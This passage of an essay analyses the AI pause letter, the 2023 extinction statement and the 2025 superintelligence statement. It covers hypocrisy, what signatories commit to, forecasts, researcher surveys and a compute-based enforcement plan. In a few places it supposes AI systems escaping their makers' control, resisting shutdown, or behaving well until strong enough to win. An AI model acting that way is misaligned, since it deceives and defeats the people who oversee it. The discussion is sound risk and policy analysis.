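Other signatories were building AI as well. Emad Mostaque headed Stability AI, which helped to create an image generator, and Connor Leahy headed the AI company Conjecture. Computing's *1000 researchers, CEOs* also mentions engineers at DeepMind. In *The hypocritical call to pause giant AI* (2023), the computer scientist Diomidis Spinellis argued that a threshold at GPT-4 mainly restrained OpenAI and gave companies that employed many of the signatories time to catch up. He thought the drafters would have set the threshold much lower if they had really wanted to reduce the danger.

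The threshold did favour those companies, but it didn't exempt them, since any company that caught up would have had to stop too. A cyclist who campaigns for a lower motorway speed limit isn't a hypocrite, because she isn't doing what she condemns. People may still reasonably take her opinion less seriously, since the limit wouldn't affect her.

In a 2010 article on hypocrisy, the philosopher R. Jay Wallace explains why it is wrong to blame others for faults one shares. Blame, in his sense, involves resentment or indignation as well as the judgement that someone did wrong. Everybody has an interest in being spared this, though people who do wrong lose some of that protection. A hypocrite exposes others to blame but shields himself from it for the same conduct. He treats his own interest as more important than theirs, and so denies that they are his equals. Blaming others therefore commits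 a person to examining their own conduct in the same way. Someone who fails to do this loses the *standing* to blame, meaning the right to make the complaint and expect an answer. They can regain it by admitting the fault and trying to correct it.

A complaint can be true even if the person making it has lost the standing to blame. If one drunk driver tells another to get off the road, the second can fairly answer "You're in no position to talk", but he should still get off the road. Likewise, Musk's conduct is not evidence that OpenAI's training runs were safe.

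Wallace's account also applies to blame rather than to requests. A smoker can ask his children not to smoke without hypocrisy, and in March the signatories were mainly making a request. By September the institute was blaming AI companies, which its executive director, Anthony Aguirre, accused of "recklessly rushing" to build more powerful systems. The institute campaigns and does research but doesn't train such systems, so it doesn't share that fault.

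Émile Torres, a philosopher and historian, makes a different accusation in Popular Science's *There's a glaring issue with the AI moratorium letter*. Torres thinks the movement behind the letter encouraged billionaires and companies to build human-level AI by presenting it as humanity's saviour, and was now panicking at the speed of progress. This charge of complicity fits Musk particularly well because he helped to found OpenAI. People who helped to start the race to build AI can't blame the companies as if they had only been watching, but they also have more reason to try to stop it, so complicity is a poor argument against signing.

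Suppose a laboratory head signs the letter and then trains a model more powerful than GPT-4. Whether she is a hypocrite depends on what she thinks laboratories ought to do. If she believes that every laboratory should stop, whatever the others do, she is breaking her own rule, and if she also blames her competitors for training such models without blaming herself, she is the kind of person Wallace describes. If she believes only that all laboratories should stop together, because stopping alone would let someone less careful take the lead, she can call for a pause and keep building without contradicting herself. The signatories asked for a pause that included "all key actors", and the institute suspected that many companies wanted one but felt unable to stop alone. Benjamin Kuipers, a computer scientist who contributed to the students' study, also thought that companies didn't trust each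 other enough to pause.

However, this defence also limits what she can complain about. If her competitors' refusal to stop excuses her training runs, her refusal excuses theirs, and she can't blame them for continuing. She can blame them for rejecting a joint pause, but only if she would really have joined it. Musk's position is weakest on this point. If he already planned to build a competitor to OpenAI when he signed, he was asking it to pause while he prepared. If he decided later, after nobody had paused, he could say he was responding to their refusal. xAI's exact founding date wouldn't settle when he decided, because people usually plan a company before they register it.

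Whether it is wrong to keep building depends on how dangerous the work is and whether stopping alone would help, and the answer is the same for people who never signed. But a signatory who isn't willing to stop on the terms she demands of others loses the standing to blame them. A laboratory head who is willing could protect that standing by publishing the conditions under which she would stop, including which competitors would also have to stop and how outsiders could check. If a competitor refused the agreement, she could blame it for refusing, but not for training models while she was still training her own.

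## The 2023 extinction statement and what acknowledging a risk implies

The signatories of the pause letter asked laboratories to stop, and none agreed. Two months later the Center for AI Safety offered a statement that required nothing of anyone, so nobody had to refuse it. The centre first shared it with a few prominent experts, including Geoffrey Hinton, who had just left Google to speak more freely. It then reached several large laboratories, where some employees signed it. At its launch on 30 May 2023 it had more than 350 signatures from executives, researchers and engineers, according to the New York Times report *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023). Pranksters had added false names to the pause letter, but the Center for AI Safety confirmed signatures by email or personal contact.

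### The sentence

The 22-word statement says that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside other risks such as pandemics and nuclear war.

Mitigating a risk means making the harm less likely or less severe. Nobody can make extinction less severe, so here "mitigating" has to mean making it less likely. It doesn't mean removing the risk. A company that creates a 10% risk and works hard to reduce it to 5% is mitigating it, although it would create no risk if it closed.

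The phrase "the risk of extinction" presupposes that there is such a risk. The security expert Bruce Schneier signed the 2023 statement without noticing this. Two days after the launch, he explained in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI* that he doesn't think AI could cause human extinction. He had read the sentence as a comparison, and thought that spending as much effort on AI as on future pandemics was "a really low bar". He admitted that he should have paid attention to the word "extinction".

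The phrase "a global priority" in the 2023 statement is weaker than "the global priority", since the world can have dozens. *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority* (Imagining the Digital Future, January 2026) uses almost the same words but replaces "global" with "overriding", and concludes that governments must ban the development of more powerful AI. Someone who signed the 2023 statement hasn't agreed that the priority is overriding or that governments must impose a ban.

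The comparison is harder to interpret because pandemics get much less effort than they deserve. Narayanan and Kapoor (2026), in *A big-tent or small-tent AI safety movement?*, cite a pre-COVID report from 2019 that put the cost of adequate preparation at one or two dollars per person per year in most countries. At least 11 high-level panels have made recommendations since the 2009 flu pandemic, and most of those recommendations came to nothing. If AI should be treated the way pandemics actually are, a government could comply by commissioning reports and not acting on them.

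Critics also disagree about whether the comparison overstates or understates the danger from AI. Cheryl Rofer, a retired nuclear scientist quoted in Salon's *Is AI really a threat on par with nuclear war?* (2023), called the extinction claim "BS" and said global warming and nuclear weapons were the real risks. A RAND scientist wrote in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025) that pandemics and nuclear war seemed more tangible to him than AI doom. But one reader of *Statement on AI Extinction*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, thought the comparison understated the danger because a nuclear war would leave survivors who could do better next time.

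### What the drafters left out

The 2023 statement gives no probability or date for extinction. Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* reports a December 2024 survey in which a quarter of researchers put the chance of extinction or extreme disempowerment at 1% or less, and a quarter put it at 25% or more. People in both groups could sign the statement, whether they were thinking of 2030 or 2130.

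The drafters also did not say how AI might cause extinction. Signatories may have feared different things, such as terrorists using AI to design a virus or a system escaping its makers' control. A reader on LessWrong wondered what they had in mind, since the discussions he had seen covered deepfakes, autonomous weapons and biased algorithms as well as designer viruses. He suggested asking each signatory to rate the probability of each danger on a list, which would have been more informative than the signatures.

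Finally, the statement proposes no remedy and gives nobody the job of providing one. Dan Hendrycks, the centre's director, told Roose that he hadn't wanted "a very large menu of 30 potential interventions", because it would dilute the message. He wanted to unite experts who shared a general concern but disagreed about particular risks and what to do.

Because the statement proposed no specific policy, Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei could sign it beside Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. If the drafters had added "so laboratories should stop training larger models", all three company heads would almost certainly have declined. If they had added "so governments should license large models", which Altman favoured, they would have lost people who thought licences protect big companies. Altman had complained that the earlier pause letter lacked technical nuance. Meyer (2023), in *Sam Altman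 has signed a new open letter on A.I.’s dangers*, pointed out that the new statement had hardly more nuance but dropped the call for a pause. Meyer thought the lack of detail had attracted the company heads because it left their future options open.

Meyer is probably right about that, but the drafters didn't necessarily make a mistake. They wanted to show that many different experts would say publicly that AI might cause extinction, and each extra demand would have shortened the list of signatories. The drawback, as in 2015, is that readers can't tell what they want done.

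### Ten worried colleagues

According to the Center for AI Safety, people find it difficult to voice concerns about the most severe risks. This helps explain why it wanted common knowledge of experts' concern, where everyone also knows that everyone else knows about it, rather than just a private count of worried experts.

Suppose ten people work in the same department. Each privately worries that AI could kill everyone, but keeps quiet because she thinks the other nine aren't worried and would laugh. Since nobody speaks, each takes the silence as proof that the others aren't worried.

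Now someone runs an anonymous survey and emails each of them separately to say that all ten are worried. Each person now knows what the others think, but she doesn't know whether they got the email, so she may still expect them to hide their worry and leave her looking foolish. If the head of department reads the result aloud at a meeting instead, everyone hears it, sees the others hear it, and knows that the others saw them hear it too.

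Suppose each of them will raise the subject only if she expects at least three colleagues to support her. Before the survey she expects none. After the email she knows that nine people agree with her, but she can't count on any of them to say so. After the meeting she can reasonably expect support, though she can't be certain of it, because colleagues who are worried may still stay silent.

The 2023 statement made it easier for researchers to raise extinction risk, because its signatories had already done so publicly and together. Before May 2023, a researcher who mentioned extinction had to show that her concern didn't come from science fiction. Afterwards, even if she hadn't signed, she could point out that Hinton and Bengio were worried too, and her colleagues would know the names. Hendrycks called the statement a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had only talked about their worries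 privately, and said that even people in AI wrongly believed there were just a handful of "doomers".

A reader on LessWrong wrote at the time that none of the 350 signatories could now deny having said that AI could cause extinction. He then corrected himself, saying that they could still back out or play down their part, as Schneier soon more or less did.

The list helps the ten colleagues most if it includes people they know. For this reason, a reader in the same discussion complained that no new names seemed to have been added since at least a day before the launch. He wrote that people he had persuaded to sign might be annoyed not to find themselves on the list, and that academics needed to know who had signed at their own institutions, because most were unlikely to collaborate with Hinton, Stuart Russell or Hassabis. Someone helping the organisers replied that new names had appeared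 since the launch and that a team was checking the rest. Some people had overlooked the verification email, some entries looked fake, and the team had to decide who was notable enough to publish. The reader accepted most of this but thought the organisers should have found more volunteers, because public attention would fade quickly.

The delay lasted only a few days, but the rule about notable people was a more lasting problem. It made the list more impressive to newspapers but less useful to an unknown lecturer looking for an ally among their colleagues.

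Events in 2026 suggest that the common knowledge didn't spread far. In September Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused AI companies of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's Alignment Science team, supported him and wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported an online panic as millions of people discovered that leading researchers routinely discuss this risk. The heads of three AI companies had signed the 2023 statement more than three years earlier, and newspapers had covered it widely. Many readers had evidently missed the news, forgotten it or not believed it.

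Even people inside AI companies are still cautious about discussing extinction publicly. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther* that the research group Palisade published interviews about extinction with people from AI laboratories, most of them former employees. He says companies discourage current employees from talking, mainly through cultural pressure.

### What follows from agreeing

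Suppose Lena runs a company that trains large models and Viktor teaches contract law at a university. Both sign the 2023 statement. Each has made a claim but not a promise. Does that commit them to making extinction risk a priority in their own work?

Saying that AI extinction risk should be a global priority doesn't logically commit a signatory to working on it. "The orchestra should play louder" doesn't imply that the flautist should, because the conductor may want more from the brass. Similarly, a dentist can consistently think that malaria should be a global priority and go on filling teeth, and Viktor can go back to contract law. Lena has a duty only if we add another premise, such as "people whose work creates a risk must help to reduce it". She probably accepts that premise, but it isn't in the statement she signed. If she does accept it, and also accepts that her models may add to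 the risk, she can't consistently deny that she must help to reduce it. The premise doesn't give Viktor the same duty, since he doesn't train models.

A person is sincere if she believes what she says. The philosopher G. E. Moore noticed that it is odd to say "It's raining, but I don't believe it". Saying "It's raining, but I'm not taking an umbrella" may be unwise, but it isn't odd in that way. So Lena can be sincere and do nothing, just as a doctor who smokes can sincerely tell his patients that smoking kills. Her conduct still provides plenty of evidence of what she believes, including her safety budget and release dates. If she tells legislators that extinction is a serious possibility and tells investors that it's science fiction, she is lying to one of the two groups.

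Viktor's sincerity is harder to check, because his working life would be much the same if he thought the idea was nonsense. But he also has less to gain by pretending. Schneier didn't believe what he had signed, but he wasn't lying, because he had misread it.

Someone can be sincere and make no logical error, yet act in a way that doesn't fit what they say. If the head of a virus laboratory signed a statement that "Preventing pandemics should be a global priority", she wouldn't have to give up virology to be consistent, but we would expect her to keep the air filters working, report accidents and not campaign against inspections just because they cost money. If she did none of this, people would reasonably ask what she had meant by "priority".

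By that standard, Lena has to spend serious money on safety, tell outsiders about dangers she discovers, and judge proposed regulations at least partly by whether they would reduce the risk. She can fairly reply that a *global* priority needs global rules and that her company can't replace them. That excuses her from measures that only work if everyone adopts them, but she can publish the results of her own safety tests whatever her rivals do. The argument that she must also stop building is a separate one, and many people made it immediately. The PC Gamer headline *AI industry begs someone to please stop the AI industry* shows how they saw the statement.

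Viktor's decisions rarely bear on extinction risk, so he can be consistent with very little effort. But if a student asks him to supervise a thesis on who is liable for an AI catastrophe, he would have to admit that he has changed his mind in order to refuse on the grounds that the subject is silly. He could still refuse because the plan is weak or because he has too many students.

The 2023 statement that mitigating the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority" commits its signatories to different things depending on what they control. Most academics who signed it are committed to almost nothing, while the few signatories whose decisions affect the risk are committed to a lot.

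### Marketing, regulation and distraction

Critics have doubted the company heads' motives from the start. The Los Angeles Times recalled its columnist Brian Merchant's argument that "apocalyptic doomsaying" about the power of AI suited the marketing strategy of someone in Altman's position. When Hubinger wrote his post in September 2026, many people took it for either a blunder or deliberate fear marketing, since Anthropic was weeks from a share offering that could value it at $2 trillion. Carissa Véliz, a philosopher at Oxford, said in The Irish Times article *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (2026) that for some people such forecasts might be a marketing strategy, "at least in part".

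Mowshowitz replies that companies trying to spread fear wouldn't discourage their own staff from talking about it, and the most worried employees wouldn't feel they had to resign before speaking. This is good evidence against the idea that companies want as much fear as possible, but weaker evidence against the idea that they want a controlled amount, delivered by the chief executive in general terms. A one-sentence statement with no probability would suit that purpose well, but an employee saying "more than 10% within a decade" probably wouldn't.

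Narayanan and Kapoor think this argument leaves out a simpler possibility, that the warnings are sincere but wrong. That seems the most sensible place for a critic to start, because the signatories' motives don't determine whether AI could kill everyone.

Others suspected that the executives wanted favourable laws. Alex Kantrowitz, a technology writer, noted that the Center for AI Safety's funding was opaque and recalled that social media companies had asked for regulation and then had a say when legislators wrote it. Roose reported that Altman supported government licences for makers of the most advanced models. A licence that costs a large company little might keep a small one out of the market. By November, in *AI Doomers Are Finally Getting Some Long Overdue Blowback*, Kantrowitz (2023) allowed that the people warning of extinction might be sincere, but thought that others were exploiting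 them and that open-source developers could suffer.

The statement can't favour large companies, because it contains no policy. But that also leaves anyone free to say which policies it implies, and company heads have better access to governments than professors do. It makes more sense to judge each proposal by whom it would burden. A rule that applies only to the few largest training runs mostly burdens the companies Kantrowitz suspected, while one that makes every developer hire a team of lawyers mostly burdens their smaller competitors.

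The complaint about distraction is older than the statement, but the statement sharpened it because extinction was its only subject. Emily Bender wrote that people should worry about the real harms companies were causing, "not abt Skynet". Seth Lazar, Jeremy Howard and Narayanan argued, in a passage Schneier quotes with approval, that most signatories themselves believed runaway AI was a long way off. If so, they argued, the signatories should give more weight to urgent problems such as inequality and the misuse of AI by governments and companies. After the British government's AI Safety Summit that November, Ahmed (2023), in *From Algorithmic Monoculture to Epistemic Monoculture?*, complained that the summit's idea of safety ignored people who had already lost state benefits through computer errors, and refugees whose asylum claims had failed because of bad translations.

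Hendrycks said at the launch that society also had to deal with present harms. The environmentalist Bill McKibben, who might have worried about AI drawing attention away from the climate, told Meyer that he had watched the world ignore climate warnings 35 years earlier and hoped it might deal with one of these challenges in time. Neither answer settles whether talk of extinction crowds out other subjects.

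Narayanan and Kapoor offer some evidence from the summer of 2026, when groups of AI agents broke into real computer systems. The break-ins got far less attention than Coxon's resignation did later, which they see as a sign of a distorted media environment. But the break-ins came before the resignation, so the panic in September can't have reduced coverage of them. Narayanan and Kapoor also point out that hacks are reported every day and that these did no known harm to ordinary people. Attention to extinction may well displace attention to other harms where time and money are limited, as in a minister's diary or a research budget, but this difference in coverage isn't evidence that it does.

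### Whether a forecast of extinction is worth anything

The statement gives no probability, so people ask the signatories for one. Hinton has estimated a 10% to 20% chance that AI causes extinction, and Amodei a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". Hubinger's figure of over 10% is for the next ten years. These estimates cover different events and periods, so nobody can average or rank them. One expert told Axios (*Here's how AI could kill us all*, 2026) that people who give such numbers are reporting a gut feeling.

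Narayanan and Kapoor (2026), in *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, reissued an essay from 2024 because they thought the numbers were influencing policy more than ever and had become no more rigorous. They describe three ways to justify a probability to somebody who doubts it:

- *Induction* uses past cases. An insurer estimates a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers. Nothing similar to extinction by AI has happened. People have tried the extinction of animal species and the industrial revolution as comparisons, but neither tells us whether anyone will build superintelligence or lose control of it.
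- *Deduction* uses a reliable model. Astronomers can estimate the risk from asteroids partly from the laws of physics, but no comparable theory covers AI and the people who build it.
- *Subjective judgement* is what remains, and a doubter has no particular reason to accept another person's judgement.

They object to governments using these particular numbers. A state that restricts what people may do owes them a justification, and "some experts feel that it's about 10%" isn't one. Their example is the freedom to release a model for anyone to download, which a government might restrict because of such numbers. They don't accuse forecasters of dishonesty, and Narayanan advises a project that collects expert forecasts about AI.

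A good record on other questions doesn't help forecasters much in estimating extinction risk. Suppose one forecaster gives each of 100 unrelated disasters a 1% chance, and another gives each 0.1%. The chance that none of them happens is 37% if the first forecaster is right (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37) and 90% if the second is. So if none happened, we would still have only modest evidence about which forecaster to trust, even though their estimates differ by a factor of ten. An extinction forecast can be scored against only one outcome, and nobody would be left to score it if extinction happened.

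Published estimates of the risk vary widely. The Irish Times cites nine forecasters who in 2023 gave a 30.5% chance that AI will kill most of humanity by 2200. It also cites a larger group, including 89 people with unusually good forecasting records, who gave a 0.38% chance of extinction by 2100. The different questions explain part of the gap, but hardly all of it. Véliz thinks the lower figure is probably nearer the truth, but concludes that the numbers differ so much because "we are clueless".

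*AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen and a co-author, 2026) breaks the question into four ways humanity could survive: science never produces extremely powerful AI, governments ban it, its goals keep it from destroying us, or people can reliably detect and disable dangerous systems. If each had an independent 50% chance of saving us, the chance of doom would be 0.5⁴, or about 6%. At 10% each, it would be 0.9⁴, or about 66%. Critics can dispute each step separately, but the result depends heavily on four probabilities that are themselves guesses.

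The other attempt is to forecast smaller disasters. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) describes a project involving the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock, in which AI forecasters estimate the chance of losses of a thousand lives or more. They put the chance that AI kills about a billion people at under 0.5% by 2030 and under 5% by 2050. People can check the forecasts of small losses to learn how good the forecasters are. That should work fairly well for misuse, since small attacks probably come before large ones. It would work badly for a system that behaves well until it is strong enough to win, because it would cause no small disasters first.

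Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, objects more broadly in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* that a scientific claim has to be one that people could prove or disprove. The 2023 statement does badly on that test because it is a judgement about what matters, like "preventing nuclear war should be a global priority", and nobody expects an experiment to settle such judgements. The factual part, that AI could cause extinction, does need evidence, and some steps in the argument are testable, such as whether AI systems resist being switched off.

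Narayanan and Kapoor's case is therefore stronger against the 2026 percentages than against the 2023 statement. Still, they point out that governments don't prepare for an alien invasion, even though nobody can rule one out. The signatories need some reason, though not necessarily a percentage, to group AI with pandemics rather than with an alien invasion. One reason is that several companies are openly trying to build systems more capable than people, while nobody is trying to bring about an alien invasion. The companies' own researchers also say that they don't know how to keep such systems under control.

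## The 2025 superintelligence statement and the idea of a conditional ban

The signatories of the 2023 extinction statement left open what anyone should do about the risk. On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute released a text whose signatories ask for something specific, "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence". They want it to stay in place at least until both of these exist:

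- a "broad scientific consensus" that developers will build superintelligence "safely and controllably";
- "strong public buy-in".

Extinction comes up only in the introduction, at the end of a list of concerns that starts with people becoming economically obsolete.

### From scientists to a public coalition

Most of the prominent signatories of the 2015 letter were scientists and technology executives. The early signatories of the 2025 statement listed in Hardin include the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser. They also include a retired chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, two evangelical leaders, an adviser to the Pope and the actor Stephen Fry.

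This coalition makes it hard to dismiss the statement as the project of one party or profession, but the list is weaker evidence of what AI researchers think than the earlier lists were. The Nobel laureates Hardin names include the economist Daron Acemoglu and the physicists Frank Wilczek and John Mather, whose prizes have nothing to do with controlling AI. The signatories also want different things. Bengio talks about how "to safely advance toward superintelligence", while Johnnie Moore, one of the evangelical leaders, calls building it immoral and "completely unnecessary".

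Some people who build AI signed as well. The Future of Life Institute's *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence*, a newsletter from around the end of October 2025, mentions researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. It names two company executives, Peng Zhang and Emad Mostaque. Mostaque headed Stability AI at the time of the pause letter. Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis had all signed the extinction statement, which called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. They apparently did not sign this one, since the institute would hardly have left them out of its newsletter. They seem to have been unwilling to call for a prohibition on what their companies are trying to build.

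Reported signature totals vary widely. AFP's first-day figure of 700 probably covers people who signed before the release, because the institute was claiming more than 15,000 by that evening. Mowshowitz, in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, counted 32,214, and the newsletter has almost 65,000 in its text and "over 65,000" in its headline. The statement's own site showed 71,390 in late July 2026. By that count, most people signed within about ten days of the launch. But the institute's main site showed almost twice as many in August. The main site may include names from other petitions, or the statement's site may have stopped updating. The lower figure is safer to cite because the statement's site at least gives the source of 5,000 of its signatures, a petition by the campaign group Ekō.

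### Pause, conditional ban and permanent ban

Supporters don't agree on what to call their demand. The institute's newsletter used "ban" in its headline, and the Center for AI Safety called it a "moratorium". Stuart Russell, who signed the statement, told the institute that it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", just a proposal to require adequate safety measures. "Conditional ban" is a better name than any of these.

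Suppose a town closes an old bridge. Closing it until Friday is a timed pause, since traffic returns on Friday regardless of what anyone has learned about the bridge. Closing it until an engineer certifies it is a conditional ban, which might last a week or forever. Closing it with no end date or condition is a permanent ban, though a later council could still change the policy and reopen the bridge.

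While nobody knows whether a technology is safe, a timed pause requires worried people to win an extension, whereas a conditional ban requires the people who want to build the technology to show that the condition holds. The 2023 pause letter mainly called for a timed pause, although the words "at least" left room for a longer one.

The signatories call for a ban "not lifted before there is" consensus and buy-in. This makes both conditions necessary for lifting it, but not sufficient. Similarly, a rule that nobody may drive before the age of 17 doesn't entitle every 17-year-old to a licence. So Moore can sign without contradiction even if he thinks nobody should ever build superintelligence, and Bengio can sign because he hopes somebody eventually will.

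Governments already impose conditional bans on new medicines, which companies can't sell until trials show they are safe enough. But a drug company may make the drug and test it on volunteers, whereas the signatories want to prohibit the development of superintelligence. Scientists would therefore have to agree that a superintelligence was safe before one existed to test. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, objected to this requirement more than to anything else in the statement. According to Mowshowitz, Ball couldn't see how existing research could continue under a rule of "until proven safe", and would have kept quiet if the signatories had said "never".

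Engineers approve nuclear reactors before anyone builds them, using physics and experience with smaller reactors. AI researchers could study weaker systems in the same way, but they would need a good theory of how the results carry over to much stronger ones. Even then they wouldn't have a proof. Mowshowitz, who signed the statement, doesn't think anyone can prove a superintelligence safe, and wants the risk to be "very low" rather than zero. If he is right, people can meet the statement's condition only if "safely" allows for some remaining risk, and the signatories don't say how much.

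### Whose agreement counts

A scientific consensus usually means that nearly all competent people accept a claim because the evidence has resolved the serious objections. It is unclear who the competent people are on superintelligence. Researchers who publish at machine-learning conferences know how the systems work, but very few have thought at length about the long-term effects, as one participant points out in *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, a forum discussion of an earlier survey. Safety researchers have thought about these effects, but many chose their subject because they were already worried. Employees of AI companies know the newest systems best, but many would lose money if a ban continued.

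It would therefore make sense to ask each group separately. If company engineers and the safety researchers who criticise them both concluded that a design was safe, that would be much better evidence than near-unanimity within either group. Still, agreement alone isn't enough. Nate Soares, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, signed the statement but pointed out in his supporting comment that a consensus of alchemists in 1100 couldn't have guaranteed a potion of immortality.

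No particular percentage of agreement among scientists is enough to settle whether to proceed, either. Suppose 95 out of 100 scientists put the chance of extinction at 0.1% and the other five put it at 50%. A vote on whether the project is safe might pass with 95% support, yet the average estimate would be about 2.6%, which is very high for a risk to everyone alive. Whether to go ahead depends on whether the five have an argument that the majority can't answer, so somebody has to examine the reasons as well as count the votes.

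The signatories also ask for agreement that superintelligence "will be" built safely, not just that it can be. A scientist might believe that a careful team could do it given ten years, but that the company most likely to try would neglect safety. To judge whether it will be built safely, she would have to predict how companies and governments will behave, and a computer science degree gives her no special ability to do that.

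A Delphi study is an established way to look for agreement among experts, who answer questions, see a summary of everyone's answers and then answer again. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) used three rounds with 272 experts in late 2025. The experts estimated that 18 of 24 risks each had a more than 10% chance of leading to a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if nothing special is done, and that five would still exceed 10% even with practical countermeasures. But a loss of $100 billion was enough to count as catastrophic, so these numbers aren't estimates of extinction risk. The method could work for superintelligence, although whoever chose the panel would strongly influence the result.

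### What AI researchers answer in surveys

The best evidence on what AI researchers think about extinction comes from surveys that Katja Grace of AI Impacts has led. She writes in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that she ran them in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The organisation published the 2024 results only in September 2026, and Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, describes them in detail.

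In December 2024 AI Impacts emailed 19,874 addresses belonging to people who had published in 2023 in one of six leading venues for AI research. It received 2,052 replies, a response rate of 10%, and kept 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake. The main question was how likely future AI advances are to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Disempowerment would include people surviving but permanently losing control, so someone who answered 10% didn't necessarily see a 10% chance that everyone dies.

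The median answer was 10%, up from 5% in 2023, but the mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. The median may overstate the change because people tend to answer such questions with round numbers. AI Impacts combined 1,489 answers to three versions of the question and found that 51% of researchers gave at least 10% and 26% gave at least 25%. A quarter gave 1% or less, as Hanania reported.

Nine in ten people did not reply, so the result could be inaccurate. If researchers who put the risk at 10% or more were twice as likely to reply as the others, they would make up about 34% of everyone invited, rather than 51%. If they were half as likely to reply, they would make up about 68%. Either way, a large number of AI researchers think there is a substantial risk. The choice of whom to invite may be a bigger problem. AI Impacts thinks researchers at the leading companies are probably underrepresented,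 because those companies now publish less at these venues. The answers were also more than 18 months old when they appeared.

Researchers who accept the risk don't necessarily want to slow down. AI Impacts asked researchers which global pace of development would make them most optimistic about the next five years, and 34% chose a faster pace, 29% the current one and 34% a slower one. Many are also more worried about other things. In the same survey, 83% of respondents had substantial or extreme concern about deepfakes and other false information, compared with 46% for powerful AI with badly chosen goals. In a separate study of more than 4,000 AI researchers, only 3% named existential risk as their main concern in response to an open-ended question. These results are compatible, since a researcher can believe there is a real chance of extinction and still worry more about immediate problems.

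A newer poll gives a different impression of what researchers want. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026) reported that more than half of the researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. This appears to be the poll by the news site Cybernews that Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* describes. It had only 103 respondents, who answered between 1 and 9 October. Even a perfectly random sample of that size has a margin of error of about ten percentage points, so a result slightly above half doesn't establish a majority.

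Reports of such surveys can also confuse very different disasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives a median expert estimate of 62%, but this is the chance that by 2050 AI will cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage.

None of these surveys is perfect, but a list of signatures can't replace them, because it leaves out everyone who read the text and declined. If 1,000 of the people on AI Impacts' list of 19,874 addresses had signed the superintelligence statement, the list of names would be impressive, but it would include only 5% of them, and we would know nothing about the rest. People who seek out a subject also tend to have unusual opinions about it. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) put a question adapted from the AI Impacts survey to the audience of a discussion at Harvard. Their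 median answer before the event was about 50%, compared with 5% among the researchers in 2023. The wording and date differed slightly, but most of a gap that large probably comes from who chose to attend.

AI researchers have no consensus that superintelligence will be safe or that it is dangerous enough to prohibit. The rule the signatories propose would keep the ban in place while this disagreement lasts, but their opponents would say the disagreement doesn't justify a ban.

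### How the public would consent

The Future of Life Institute commissioned a poll of Americans to go with the launch. Hardin reports that 64% thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, 73% wanted robust regulation and 5% supported the current unregulated development. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, restated the last figure as "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". That doesn't follow, because people who don't support the status quo may be undecided or may want some other rule that still allows a race.

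The poll is decent evidence that the American public hasn't given "strong buy-in" yet. It is less useful for deciding what would count as buy-in later. Many of the 64% might change their minds as soon as scientists agreed, in which case the public condition would add little to the scientific one. A majority in one poll might also disappear after a week of bad news. A referendum or a legislative vote would be harder to reverse and would make someone responsible for the decision. But superintelligence would affect every country, and the signatories don't say whether people in India or Nigeria would also have a vote.

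Organisations can express or withhold some of this consent. In March 2026 the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the Congress of Christian Leaders joined the Future of Life Institute in endorsing *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which calls for keeping people in charge of AI. Unlike an individual signatory such as Prince Harry, a union can speak for other people if it consults its members.

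One reader of Mowshowitz's post objected that no technology, from fire and the printing press to cars, had ever met such conditions. This is a good argument against asking for public consent to every invention, but a weaker one against asking for it with superintelligence, because nobody thought the printing press might kill everyone. Soares dislikes the consent condition because he thinks progress in general shouldn't be subject to a public veto, though he also thinks the public is right to object to this race.

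### Could anyone enforce it?

Ball called the statement counterproductive and silly. He argued that if no worldwide body enforces the ban, somebody will build superintelligence soon after it becomes possible, and that a body that does enforce it will have essentially unchecked power. Sriram Krishnan, then an AI adviser at the White House, agreed with him and called the statement a "Stop AI" letter.

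Scott Alexander replied that people can establish that they care about a problem before working out the details. Tegmark pointed out that campaigners called for a ban on child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Ball answered that restrictions on child labour are far easier to implement, and he is right. A factory inspector can see a ten-year-old at a loom and send him home, but inspecting a superintelligence once it is finished may be too late. A workable law would have to stop developers earlier, using something inspectors can measure.

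Four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence, have published a plan for doing this. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose the following:

1. The United States and China lead a coalition of states and run its executive council. They attract other countries with security and access to AI for permitted uses, and can put sanctions on those that refuse.
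2. The coalition prohibits any training run of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. Runs of between 10²² and 10²⁴ need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones need neither.
3. Nobody may keep computing power equivalent to more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility.
4. Police and intelligence agencies find existing chips, and the coalition tracks new ones from the factory. Inspectors check whether their owners are running old models or training new ones.
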